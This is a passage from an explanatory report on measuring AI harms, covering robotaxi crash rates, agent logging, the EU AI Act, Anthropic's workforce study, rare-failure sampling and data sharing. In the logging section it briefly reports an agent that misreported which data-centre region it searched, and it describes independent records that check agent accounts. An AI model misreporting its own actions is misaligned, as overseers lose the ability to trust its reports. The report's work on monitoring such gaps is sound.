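Each phase would call for a different response, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits. To identify the phase, they correct the counts for the delay between an event and its report, divide by a measure of exposure, and adjust for media attention. They then use statistical methods to look for lasting shifts in the adjusted counts.

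They tested this on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars that the AI Incident Database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. For comparison, they used California's collision reports, which should be close to the truth because the state requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 on, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The news-based database was close to useless for following the risk from month to month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and their phases matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

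In the four years with mileage data, incidents per million miles fell while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing deployment explains the count, but a fall of that size could easily occur by chance (p = 0.27).

They propose having experts interpret the data. They read the incident reports themselves and identified three turning points in California: the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in 2016, its rival Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. To judge risk from these, they assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so incidents mostly follow miles driven, but that presupposes an answer about risk. They acknowledge that their method detects changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk, and they already knew the industry's history. A fairer test would give the reports to experts on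 another technology and compare their judgements with records they hadn't seen.

Deepfakes have no official record to check incident counts against. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To approximate exposure, they counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every two years. After they adjusted for these and for Google searches for "deepfake", the risk stepped up in March 2022 and stayed higher for 43 months, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023.

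The step remained when the method's settings changed, but its meaning is less certain. GitHub stars measure interest among programmers, so they don't count people who make fakes with commercial apps. The adjustment for searches can also remove real harm from the trend. If a wave of scams leads people to search for "deepfake", the model treats part of that wave as media noise.

The choice of phase also depended on a judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the period since 2022 was endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues called it unmitigated because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. They may be right, but a regulator would respond quite differently to the two labels.

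### Compulsory crash reports without the miles

Automated driving has much better data than chatbots or deepfakes. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required certain companies to report crashes that happen while automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to stay attentive.

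Companies have five days to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle. If another car lightly bumps a parked robotaxi, the crash usually doesn't have to be reported.

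Mengesha and colleagues also found 537 crashes of automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that such vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. Their method gives this change a 91 percent weight for "mitigating". But the $1,000 threshold complicates this result. From 16 June 2025, companies no longer had to report some minor crashes, so the rule change itself made crashes less likely to be reported.

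The mileage for 2025 is also uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using 68 percent alone gives about 137 million miles for 2025 and a rate of 7.5. In that case, about 270 missing crashes would erase the whole improvement. The rate probably fell, but 91 percent looks too high for the chance that it did.

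Incidents can go unreported even when reporting is compulsory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Manufacturers of Level 2 cars may not know about a crash, because most of these cars belong to private owners and some can't send data back to the company. A manufacturer with good telemetry may therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars are just as safe.

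NHTSA doesn't require companies to report miles driven or fleet size. It said in the 2026 notice that the order gives early warning of defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a company, and it considers a general requirement too burdensome. The burden argument is weak, since about 67 companies would each add one number a month to a system that already takes industry 19,208 hours a year. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, more than five times Mengesha and colleagues' total for 2025. Without mileage, a chart of those reports would look alarming even if the cars were getting safer.

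The rules may still change. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate planned rule on automated driving, for which NHTSA would identify metrics to track safety outcomes.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which had reached about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, across five areas. To compare itself with people, it uses the human crash rate on surface streets where it operates to calculate how many crashes people would have had over the same distance. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

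Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent due to chance alone. For airbag crashes, the reported reduction is 82 percent, or 357 fewer, which implies about 78 crashes where human drivers would have had 435. This estimate is more precise because it is based on more crashes.

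Human drivers' crashes also go unreported some of the time, which can make robotaxis look worse by comparison. Suppose police record four crashes per million miles by human drivers, and a robotaxi company reports five. The robotaxis' reported rate is 25 percent higher. If people report only 60 percent of comparable crashes, the true human rate is 6.7, and the robotaxis' rate is 25 percent lower. Waymo (2023) argued for comparing only crashes that people would typically report, of which it counted two in its first million driverless miles. An early study by Kusano and colleagues corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type over 7.1 million Waymo miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury.

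Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. The same paper describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent against recent cars with modern driver assistance, which suggests that most of the difference didn't come from comparing new robotaxis with old cars.

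Some disputes remain even with data this good. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object to extending Waymo's record to rural roads, because Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. Catastrophic crashes are also too rare for firm conclusions. US drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and at that rate even 271 million miles would produce only about three. Waymo's figures also can't be used to judge companies that keep their mileage private.

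*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the last problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. A low share of crashes at intersections, for example, suggests that the cars handle intersections relatively well. But if a company's crashes of every type doubled, the mix would stay the same, so this method can't replace a crash rate.

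### What to count for chatbots and agents

Dividing harms by all chatbot messages can mislead, because messages are less uniform than miles driven on similar roads. A message can be a recipe request or a cry for help. If recipe requests doubled and nothing else changed, self-harm incidents per million messages would fall, though the chatbot would be no safer for anyone in distress. A better denominator is the number of occasions when the harm could have happened.

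| Harm | Easy denominator | Better denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | Weekly users | Conversations in which someone mentions suicidal thoughts |
| Chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | All messages | Answers to health questions |
| Agent deletes the wrong files | Sessions | Attempts to delete or overwrite files |
| Agent pays the wrong supplier | Business customers | Payments the agent makes |
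| Police arrest the wrong person after a false match | Police forces with the software | Arrests that follow a match |
| Deepfake scam takes someone's money | Internet users | People whom scammers contact |

The easy denominators are often public or can be estimated from web traffic. AI companies or their customers hold most of the better ones, such as the number of conversations about suicide. A company has to classify conversations to count these, so changing the classifier can shift the incident rate, just as it can shift a usage index.

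Agent sessions are getting longer, which also makes trends harder to read. Suppose an agent takes 10 actions per session one year and 100 the next, while the share of sessions in which it deletes something important rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The rate per session has risen fivefold, but the rate per action has halved. The developer can fairly conclude that each action has become safer, but a customer deciding whether to leave the agent running overnight should use the rate per session.

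## Keeping logs and telemetry from deployed systems

Nobody can calculate a rate per session or per action unless the organisation running the agent recorded what the agent did. The organisation can't recover actions its software never logged, so it has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

### Metrics, traces and audit logs

Suppose the bakery uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Metrics are totals and averages, such as the number of payments made today, the share that failed and the cost of running the model. They take up little space, so the bakery can keep them for years. A sudden rise in failed payments shows when something changed, but not why.

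A trace records one task step by step, including each request to the model, each tool the agent used and how long each step took. Developers read traces to find out why a task went wrong. An audit log records who did what, when, and with whose permission. The operator protects it from later changes so that an auditor or a court can rely on it.

Agent software often also saves checkpoints, copies of everything the agent is working with, so that it can resume after a crash. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026), two engineers at Oracle, point out that each checkpoint repeats everything in the earlier ones. Checkpoints therefore take up a lot of space, and lose most of their value when the task ends.

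The bakery can calculate new metrics from old traces, such as the payment failure rate for each supplier. It couldn't calculate that rate if it had kept only a daily count of failed payments, because it can't reconstruct traces from metrics. A sensible policy is to keep metrics indefinitely, traces for as long as an investigation might need them, and the audit log for as long as anyone might dispute a payment.

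### Tracing a duplicate payment

In July the flour supplier returns $480 because the bakery has paid the same invoice twice. A good log entry for the second payment would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 June 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Task and step | Task 2291, step 6 |
| Requester | The bookkeeper, who asked the agent to pay the week's invoices |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version; version 7 of the bakery's instructions |
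| Tool called | Bank transfer of $480 to the flour supplier, payment number 88130 |
| Data touched | Read invoice 417 and the list of June payments |
| Human approval | None; the agent may pay up to $500 without asking |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment |
| Later outcome | Supplier returned the money on 3 July; bakery had already paid on 29 May |

The bookkeeper finds this entry by its payment number. The bank accepted the transfer, so there was no technical failure, and the supplier and amount match the invoice, so the agent didn't misread it. But the agent checked the invoice only against June's payments, and the bakery had already paid it in May. The bookkeeper then looks up version 7 of the instructions, which a colleague introduced on 8 June, and finds that it told the agent to check "this month's payments". The payment was below the approval limit, so nobody reviewed it before it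 went out.

The bookkeeper can use the same fields to list every payment the agent made under version 7, then check each one against the previous months to see how far the problem spread. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of payments on that list.

Most logs lack the last row, which records the outcome. The bakery's duplicate payment looked like a success for three weeks because the agent's part of the log ended when the bank accepted the payment. The bakery could add the outcome only because the agent's log and the bank statement both included the payment number. An organisation that wants to measure effects should therefore give each action an identifier that its other systems also record, such as those that hold payments, complaints or patients' test results.

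Inconsistent formats can make even complete logs hard to use. One system may record local time and another UTC, or one may record an exact model version and another only "latest". Vispute and Kadam compare free-form notes in traces to customer addresses typed into a comment box instead of separate columns for street and city. People can read such notes individually but can't reliably tally what thousands of them contain. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has conventions for recording calls to models and tools. These make it easier to combine data from different products, but each organisation still has to agree on definitions for its own fields, such as what counts as human approval.

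### Can anyone trust the log?

An agent's log of its own actions can be wrong. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching a data centre region in Montreal when it had sent the request to one in Ashburn. They therefore use separate programs to record the agent's tool requests, typed commands and changes to files. The agent can read these records but can't alter them. After each session, a script compares them with the agent's account and gives the account a score between 0 and 1. The comparison shows which actions the agent failed to report and which reported actions may never have happened.

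This method can't verify the agent's reasons, because an agent can make the same request for different reasons in two runs and leave identical records. The agent's explanations are still worth keeping, for example to study how often it changes its plan, but they are weak evidence of why it did something. Vispute and Kadam have so far tried their approach in only one preliminary deployment.

People can also change a log after the event. Linked hashes make this easier to detect. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find another text with the same code. The logging software calculates each record's code from the record itself and the previous code:

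h₆ = H(record 6, h₅)

h₇ = H(record 7, h₆)

Suppose that after the supplier complains, someone at the bakery changes the approval field in record 6 from "none" to "bookkeeper". Record 6 no longer matches h₆. If they also replace h₆, h₇ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone with full control of the log could change a record and recalculate all the later codes in seconds. To make such tampering detectable, the bakery can send the newest code to its accountant every night. Any change to older records would then produce a code that differs from the accountant's copy. An insider could still alter or delete records of anything the agent had done since the last code was sent.

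Linked hashes also can't show that a log is complete or that a record was true when it was written, so the false entry about Montreal would pass every check.

Deleting personal data from the log would also break the chain, which is a problem when privacy law requires deletion. The bakery could store personal details in a separate file and put only their hash in the log. It should add a random number to the details before hashing them, because otherwise someone could work out a short text, such as a name, by hashing likely candidates. The bakery could then delete the details and the random number without breaking the chain.

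### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For most systems the Act doesn't list specific fields. It does for remote biometric identification, which includes police use of facial recognition to find an unknown suspect. Those logs must include at least:

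- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

In the Louisiana case, a log like this would have recorded which image led to the false match and who was supposed to check it.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require both the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, require something different. Some harms take longer than that to discover. A rejected job applicant might learn a year later that an AI system had screened the applications, and by then the employer could lawfully have deleted the log. Employers would do better to base the period on how long people have to bring a claim.

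Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers have to follow a written plan and collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. This duty is broader than the duty to report serious incidents, because providers have to look for problems before anyone complains.

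The logging duties take effect at the same time as the other postponed high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, that is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Like the duty to report incidents, the monitoring duty in Article 72 probably doesn't apply to anyone before these dates. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* lists post-market monitoring among the areas affected by the amendment, so providers should base their monitoring plans on the amended text.

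An organisation that buys such a system before then should still ask for logs in the contract. The Act requires users to keep only the logs they control, so a user whose records are on the supplier's servers may have none.

### A privacy choice at PegasusAI Studio

Detailed logs can reveal a lot about the people who work with an agent. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to limit this. The paper's platform lets scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared research computers. Its operators need to know who is using the machines and what it costs, but a scientist may not want them to read about an unpublished idea.

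Studio always collects usage metrics, such as the number of tokens and messages, the time each tool took and the model used. It keeps the text of prompts and answers, and the exact commands the agent ran, only for users who agree. Users make this choice during an introductory tour, with no answer preselected, and can change it later. If the software can't read the setting, it treats the user as having refused. Each trace carries a consent mark, and the central collector removes the text from any trace without one. This protects a user who has just withdrawn consent even if a program is still running with the old setting.

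Studio links the metrics to individual users, though, and a dashboard shows administrators what each person's use costs. The conversations it keeps are a self-selected sample. If scientists with sensitive projects tend to refuse, Studio's operators will learn less about how agents fail on those projects.

The rule also makes it harder to investigate when something goes wrong. Every agent acts under its user's identity and with no more than that user's access, so the operators can trace each computing job to a person. But if the user refused consent, the operators have no central record of the exact commands the agent ran. They also can't tell from the job scheduler's records whether an agent submitted a job or the user submitted it by hand. These gaps may be acceptable for research computing, where users must approve every submission by default. A bank whose agents move money should always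 log the payment instructions and the approval, and make logging optional only for the surrounding conversation.

Studio's records have helped fix real failures. One team used Studio to reconstruct images of the black hole M87 from telescope data, and the first two runs failed. An agent read the job logs and found that three of the four software packages the computation needed were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt them, and the third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. Thareja and colleagues chose their own examples and haven't compared this approach with debugging without an agent.

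Thareja and colleagues have also tried to fill in missing outcomes. After a failed run, Studio records whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether they tried again and how the new run ended. It then asks the user whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem, but limits how often it asks so that people don't get used to dismissing the question. The answers should eventually show which actions agents can safely take without approval, but the researchers had no answers to report.

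### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce shows how much an employer can learn by combining its records. Wilmers and colleagues used 17 interviews, a staff survey, employment files, logs of AI use, counts of work completed, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' scorecards. Their best-known result is that there were six interactive agent hours for every employee hour.

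*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study (2026), explains how the ratio of agent hours to employee hours is calculated. Agent hours are the running time of sessions that employees started themselves, plus the running time of any further agents those sessions launched. A session that launches ten agents for an hour therefore adds ten agent hours. Employee hours are the number of staff multiplied by 40 hours a week. A ratio of 6 means 240 agent hours per employee per week, or fewer than one and a half agents running day and night. If employees really work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls to 4.8.

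The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If it includes shorter ones, some of the agents' working hours are time spent waiting for a person. That could be a large share, since *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions. A faster model could also lower the ratio by doing the same work in fewer hours. The ratio measures intensity of use, so an employer shouldn't read it as six employees' worth of work.

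News reports differ on when agents overtook people. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relies on a Guardian article, gives May. Different definitions may explain this. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, says the March figure includes agents that run without an employee directing them, while the six-to-one ratio excludes them.

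In another case, Bot Mutiny reports that employees spend 22 percent of their time managing agents, but the figure is a share of Claude sessions, not working hours. It comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who used a classifier to identify "meta-work", such as planning for agents and monitoring them, from one-line summaries of chats. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive Claude sessions.

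To estimate the effect on output, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and adjusted for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters added much more code. Code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. This is a useful check on quality, but it would miss faults that nobody had found yet.

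These records are less useful for judging whether the extra activity was worthwhile. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study contains no discussion of whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Linking code to a better product, more customers or fewer failures is much harder than counting it.

The hiring figures are also shares of a rapidly growing total, so a falling junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior staff. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. But the whole company tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments grew at the same pace, they would have about twice as many junior staff as before, since 14 percent of the tripled staff is twice 21 percent of the original staff. AI may well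 have reduced junior hiring even so, and about a third of machine learning managers said that it had made them hire less.

Results from one AI company can't tell us what will happen elsewhere. Anthropic's employees build the product they use, much of their work is software, and fast growth made it easier to move people into new roles. A hospital or a bakery has none of these advantages. Anthropic hasn't published the raw data, so outsiders can't check the results, and it may benefit from showing that its product changes companies this much. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers questioned Anthropic's motives shortly before an expected stock market listing. The study is more useful as a model for other employers' measurements than as a forecast of their results.

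An employer that can combine calendars, messages and AI logs to study a company could also use them to monitor and judge individuals. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the study described private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". In *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs*, Cawley (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Workers who expect managers to judge them by their logs may start pointless agent sessions to look productive, or do sensitive work with a private chatbot, and either would make the data worse.

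Employers can reduce this risk by keeping the logs away from managers who decide on pay and promotion, and by reporting results only for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified. Investigators tracing a particular failure could still get access to the relevant records. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

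### Looking for rare failures

People can't read everything that busy agents produce. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that reading one week's output from an Anthropic engineer's agents would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. Organisations therefore have to review a sample, and finding no failures in it can reassure them more than it should.

Suppose a fraction *p* of an agent's actions are harmful. The chance that *n* randomly chosen records contain no harmful action is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5 percent:

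(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If reviewers check n random records and find no cases of a rare event, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. For 300,000 records, that limit is about 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding no cases.

| Records reviewed, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful actions this allows in 10 million |
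|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

So an agent that takes 10 million actions a month could harm someone about 100 times a month even if the largest of these reviews found no harmful records. Finding one harmful record among the 300,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 63,000.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 50,000. At one minute per record, checking 300,000 records would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, so most organisations would use a language model instead. They would then need to measure how many failures the model misses, for example by adding known failures to the records.

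It also assumes the records are independent. If the 300,000 actions come from only 3,000 sessions, and actions in the same session tend to be either all correct or all wrong, the sample contains little more information than 3,000 independent records would.

Reviewing the riskiest actions separately is much more efficient. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million actions delete files. A random sample of 300,000 actions would include only about 3,000 deletions. Even if none of those were harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100 harmful deletions in all. Checking 30,000 randomly chosen deletions and finding none harmful would reduce that upper limit to about 10, with a tenth of the work. An organisation can do this only if its log records which tool the agent called.

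Some organisations save storage by keeping only a random sample of traces, which is fine for estimating how long a typical task takes. But if a serious failure happens five times and the organisation keeps 1 percent of traces, there is a 95 percent chance that it has no trace of any of them. The organisation should keep the audit log for every action, the full trace for every error, complaint and high-risk action, and a random sample of everything else. Each sampled trace should include its chance of selection, so that analysts can weight it correctly. Without weighting, if the organisation kept every failed task but only 1 percent of successful ones, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would appear to fail about once in 11.

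## Getting data from AI companies to outside researchers and governments

A company with complete logs can investigate its own AI agents, but economists and regulators who want to compare companies usually can't see any of those logs. Most of what outsiders know about AI use comes from figures that AI companies chose to publish. Independent collections such as the AI Observatory are only a partial check on those figures, because they depend on people who volunteer their conversations.

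### The case for access, and the companies' objections

In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) argued for opening up usage data. At the time, AI companies let outsiders probe their models for flaws but revealed almost nothing about what people used the models for.

Officials can't rank risks without knowing how common they are. Early research found, for example, that high school students cheated no more after ChatGPT came out than before, although parents and teachers had expected a surge. Usage data can also show what users lose because of a safeguard. In 2024, after researchers found chatbots giving voters wrong polling places and registration rules, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. Nobody outside Google could judge whether this protected voters or deprived them of useful answers,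 because that depends on how many people were asking and what they wanted to know.

Some harms are also hard to predict. When children began eating laundry detergent pods, journalists and health officials could respond because the craze had spread publicly on social media. If a chatbot recommended something equally dangerous, it would do so in private conversations that they couldn't see.

AI companies publish much more now than in 2024, including Anthropic's index and Google's ATLAS. But they still choose which questions to study, so Nicholas's argument applies to everything they leave out.

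The most serious objection to sharing is user privacy. People ask chatbots about illness, therapy and sex, and employees paste in source code and confidential business data. Deleting names doesn't always make users anonymous, since a question about a rare disease in a small town may identify the person who asked it. People who fear exposure may also stop asking questions whose answers would have helped them.

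Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Researchers at UC Berkeley trained an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. According to Nicholas, the model had about 90 percent of GPT-4's performance and cost $300 to train. This is a good reason to withhold the full text of millions of conversations, but not to withhold counts, such as how many people asked about taxes, because nobody can train a chatbot on them.

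Nicholas adds that companies worry the data might damage their reputations by showing that people use a product harmfully or that it works less well than advertised. The public has a strong interest in knowing these things, so companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding who gets access.

Sharing data takes staff time, which Nicholas doesn't discuss. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns employers that taking part in a federal scheme would involve their legal, personnel, technology and privacy teams. A large AI company that already produces a usage index should need little extra work to share the same figures in another format.

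### Eight routes out of the company

| Route | Who chooses the question | What outsiders can check | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The company | Whether the figures are consistent with one another | Very low |
| Downloadable aggregates | The company sets the categories; anyone can analyse them | The calculations, but not the labels or the sample | Low, if the company removes small groups |
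| Approved queries run inside the company | Researchers, if the company agrees | Their own code and results, but not whether the data are complete | Low for one query; grows with each answer |
| Secure research centre | Researchers, within an approved project | Individual records, if the centre holds them | Researchers may recognise someone |
| Transfer to a statistical agency | The agency, within the limits of what it receives | The agency can compare the data with official records; the public sees totals | A leak, or misuse by the government |
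| User donation | Researchers | Whole conversations, but not how donors differ from other users | High for donors and for people they mention |
| Outside audit | Whoever writes the auditor's contract | The auditor can check records and labels; the public sees the conclusions | A few more people see private data |
| Legal compulsion | Legislators or a regulator | Whatever the law specifies | Highest if officials can demand conversations |

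A law can make any of the other seven routes compulsory, so the choice between voluntary and compulsory access is separate from the choice of data.

Published summaries are safe, but they may not answer an official's question. Nicholas suggests that companies also take questions from experts. If someone fell seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, health officials could ask how many people use the chatbot to diagnose it. Even the company might struggle to answer, because some people would be asking about the disease out of curiosity or to test the chatbot after seeing the story in the news.

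Approved queries give researchers more control. Social Science One's *How will individuals’ privacy be protected when companies share data?* describes a procedure in which researchers write their analysis code using a synthetic dataset of invented records, then submit the code for someone to run on the real data. But invented records don't contain the unexpected features of the real data. A researcher who had seen only a synthetic version of WildChat would probably not have thought to exclude 200,000 conversations from a single online agent.

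In a secure research centre, which Nicholas calls a data clean room, researchers analyse data under monitoring and can take out only results. In June, OpenAI (2026) invited economists to apply to its Economic Research Exchange, which is less open than a clean room. Each chosen project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI rules out sharing conversations under any circumstances.

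Researchers in the Exchange design and run their own analyses. But OpenAI gives priority to questions that interest its own economists, sees findings before the project ends, and reviews work before publication. It says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and context. If an unflattering paper never appeared, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had held it back to protect privacy or to avoid embarrassment. Publishing a list of accepted projects and their planned completion dates would at least show which ones had not been published. Nicholas would go further by having neutral third parties approve projects and giving companies no final say over publication.

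Data donation by users depends least on the company. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to download their own data, which they can then pass to a researcher. Volunteers can also install a browser extension that copies what they see on screen, though companies may try to stop this. In 2021 Facebook shut down Ad Observer, a New York University project in which volunteers shared the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the Commission replied that the agreement did not prohibit the project. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect such tools explicitly. Legal protection would cost little and let users decide whether to share their data, but it wouldn't make the volunteers more representative.

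### What noise protects, and what it costs

Removing small groups from a table doesn't fully protect people in the larger ones. Suppose a company reports that 40 users in a county asked about debt relief, then reports 39 a week later, after one resident deletes their account. A neighbour who knows about the deletion can work out that the resident had asked about debt relief.

Differential privacy, one of the methods that Nicholas suggests testing, prevents this by adding a random number to each count before publication. A common version draws the number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors rare. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a standard deviation of

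√2 / ε,

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.8. Any published result is then at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a given person's data as without it, and the reverse also holds. The neighbour can no longer learn much from a change of one.

Noise of this size distorts a count of 40 by about 7 percent and a count of 4,000 by 0.07 percent. Changes over time are harder to detect than levels because both of the counts being compared contain noise. If the number of users rises from 40 to 44, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4, as large as the rise itself.

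The noise must also be larger if one person can affect a count more than once. If the company counts conversations instead of people, with a limit of 20 per person, it needs 20 times as much noise, or a standard deviation of about 57. That is larger than a count of 40 but only 1.4 percent of a count of 4,000.

Repeated queries cause a similar problem. A researcher who got 100 separately randomised answers to the same question could average them, which would cut the noise from 2.8 to 0.28 and reveal the true count. The company therefore has to limit the total privacy loss. Under the simplest rule, the ε values of all the answers add up. Spreading ε = 0.5 over 100 answers gives each a standard deviation of 283, which is 7 percent of a count of 4,000. Better accounting methods reduce the extra noise but don't remove it.

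The noise would barely affect an economist's estimate of how many Americans use AI for writing. But it could hide the pattern from a safety researcher looking for 15 people who received dangerous medical advice. That researcher would do better with individual records in a secure centre. Noise designed to protect individuals also gives businesses little protection. If 300 employees of one bank ask about the same takeover, noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 hides each employee's question but not the bank's interest in the deal.

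### The Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub

The US government's main attempt to obtain company data is the AI Workforce Hub, which the Trump administration proposed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), the hub was meant to publish recurring analyses and prepare scenarios for different levels of AI impact. Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, said many of the companies involved had never shared data this way.

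The web page of the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* lists 41 founding partners that have committed to sharing "data and insights". They include the large AI providers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other partners include the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn, the payments company Ramp, the personnel software companies UKG and Workday, and large employers such as Walmart and PepsiCo. In July 2026, the list did not include Anthropic or ADP, whose payroll records produced the best-known results on young workers.

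This mix could be more useful than any AI company's records alone, because the partners hold data on AI use, spending, job advertisements and employment. But the department would have to link the datasets. Otherwise, if Ramp reported that more restaurants were buying AI and Indeed reported fewer restaurant jobs, nobody could tell whether the restaurants buying AI were the ones with fewer jobs.

In August 2026, acting labor secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios that the Labor Department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*). He said OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among those sharing data about how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. That description could cover anything from monthly token counts for each industry to a few sales forecasts. Sonderling promised to publish the findings,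 but none appear to have come out by early December 2026.

The department also has to convince people of the findings. In 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Sonderling expects AI to augment jobs and create new ones, and works for an administration that doubts AI will cause widespread job losses. The hub would be more credible if the department published its methods and release dates before it saw the results.

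Voluntary participation could bias the results even if everyone involved were impartial. The Conference Board warns that firms where AI has had sensitive effects on the workforce may decline to share data. Suppose AI has led 20 of 100 companies to cut junior hiring. If only 5 of those 20 take part, along with 60 of the other 80, the data will show cuts at 5 of 65 companies, or about 8 percent instead of the true 20 percent.

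### The Workforce Transparency Act

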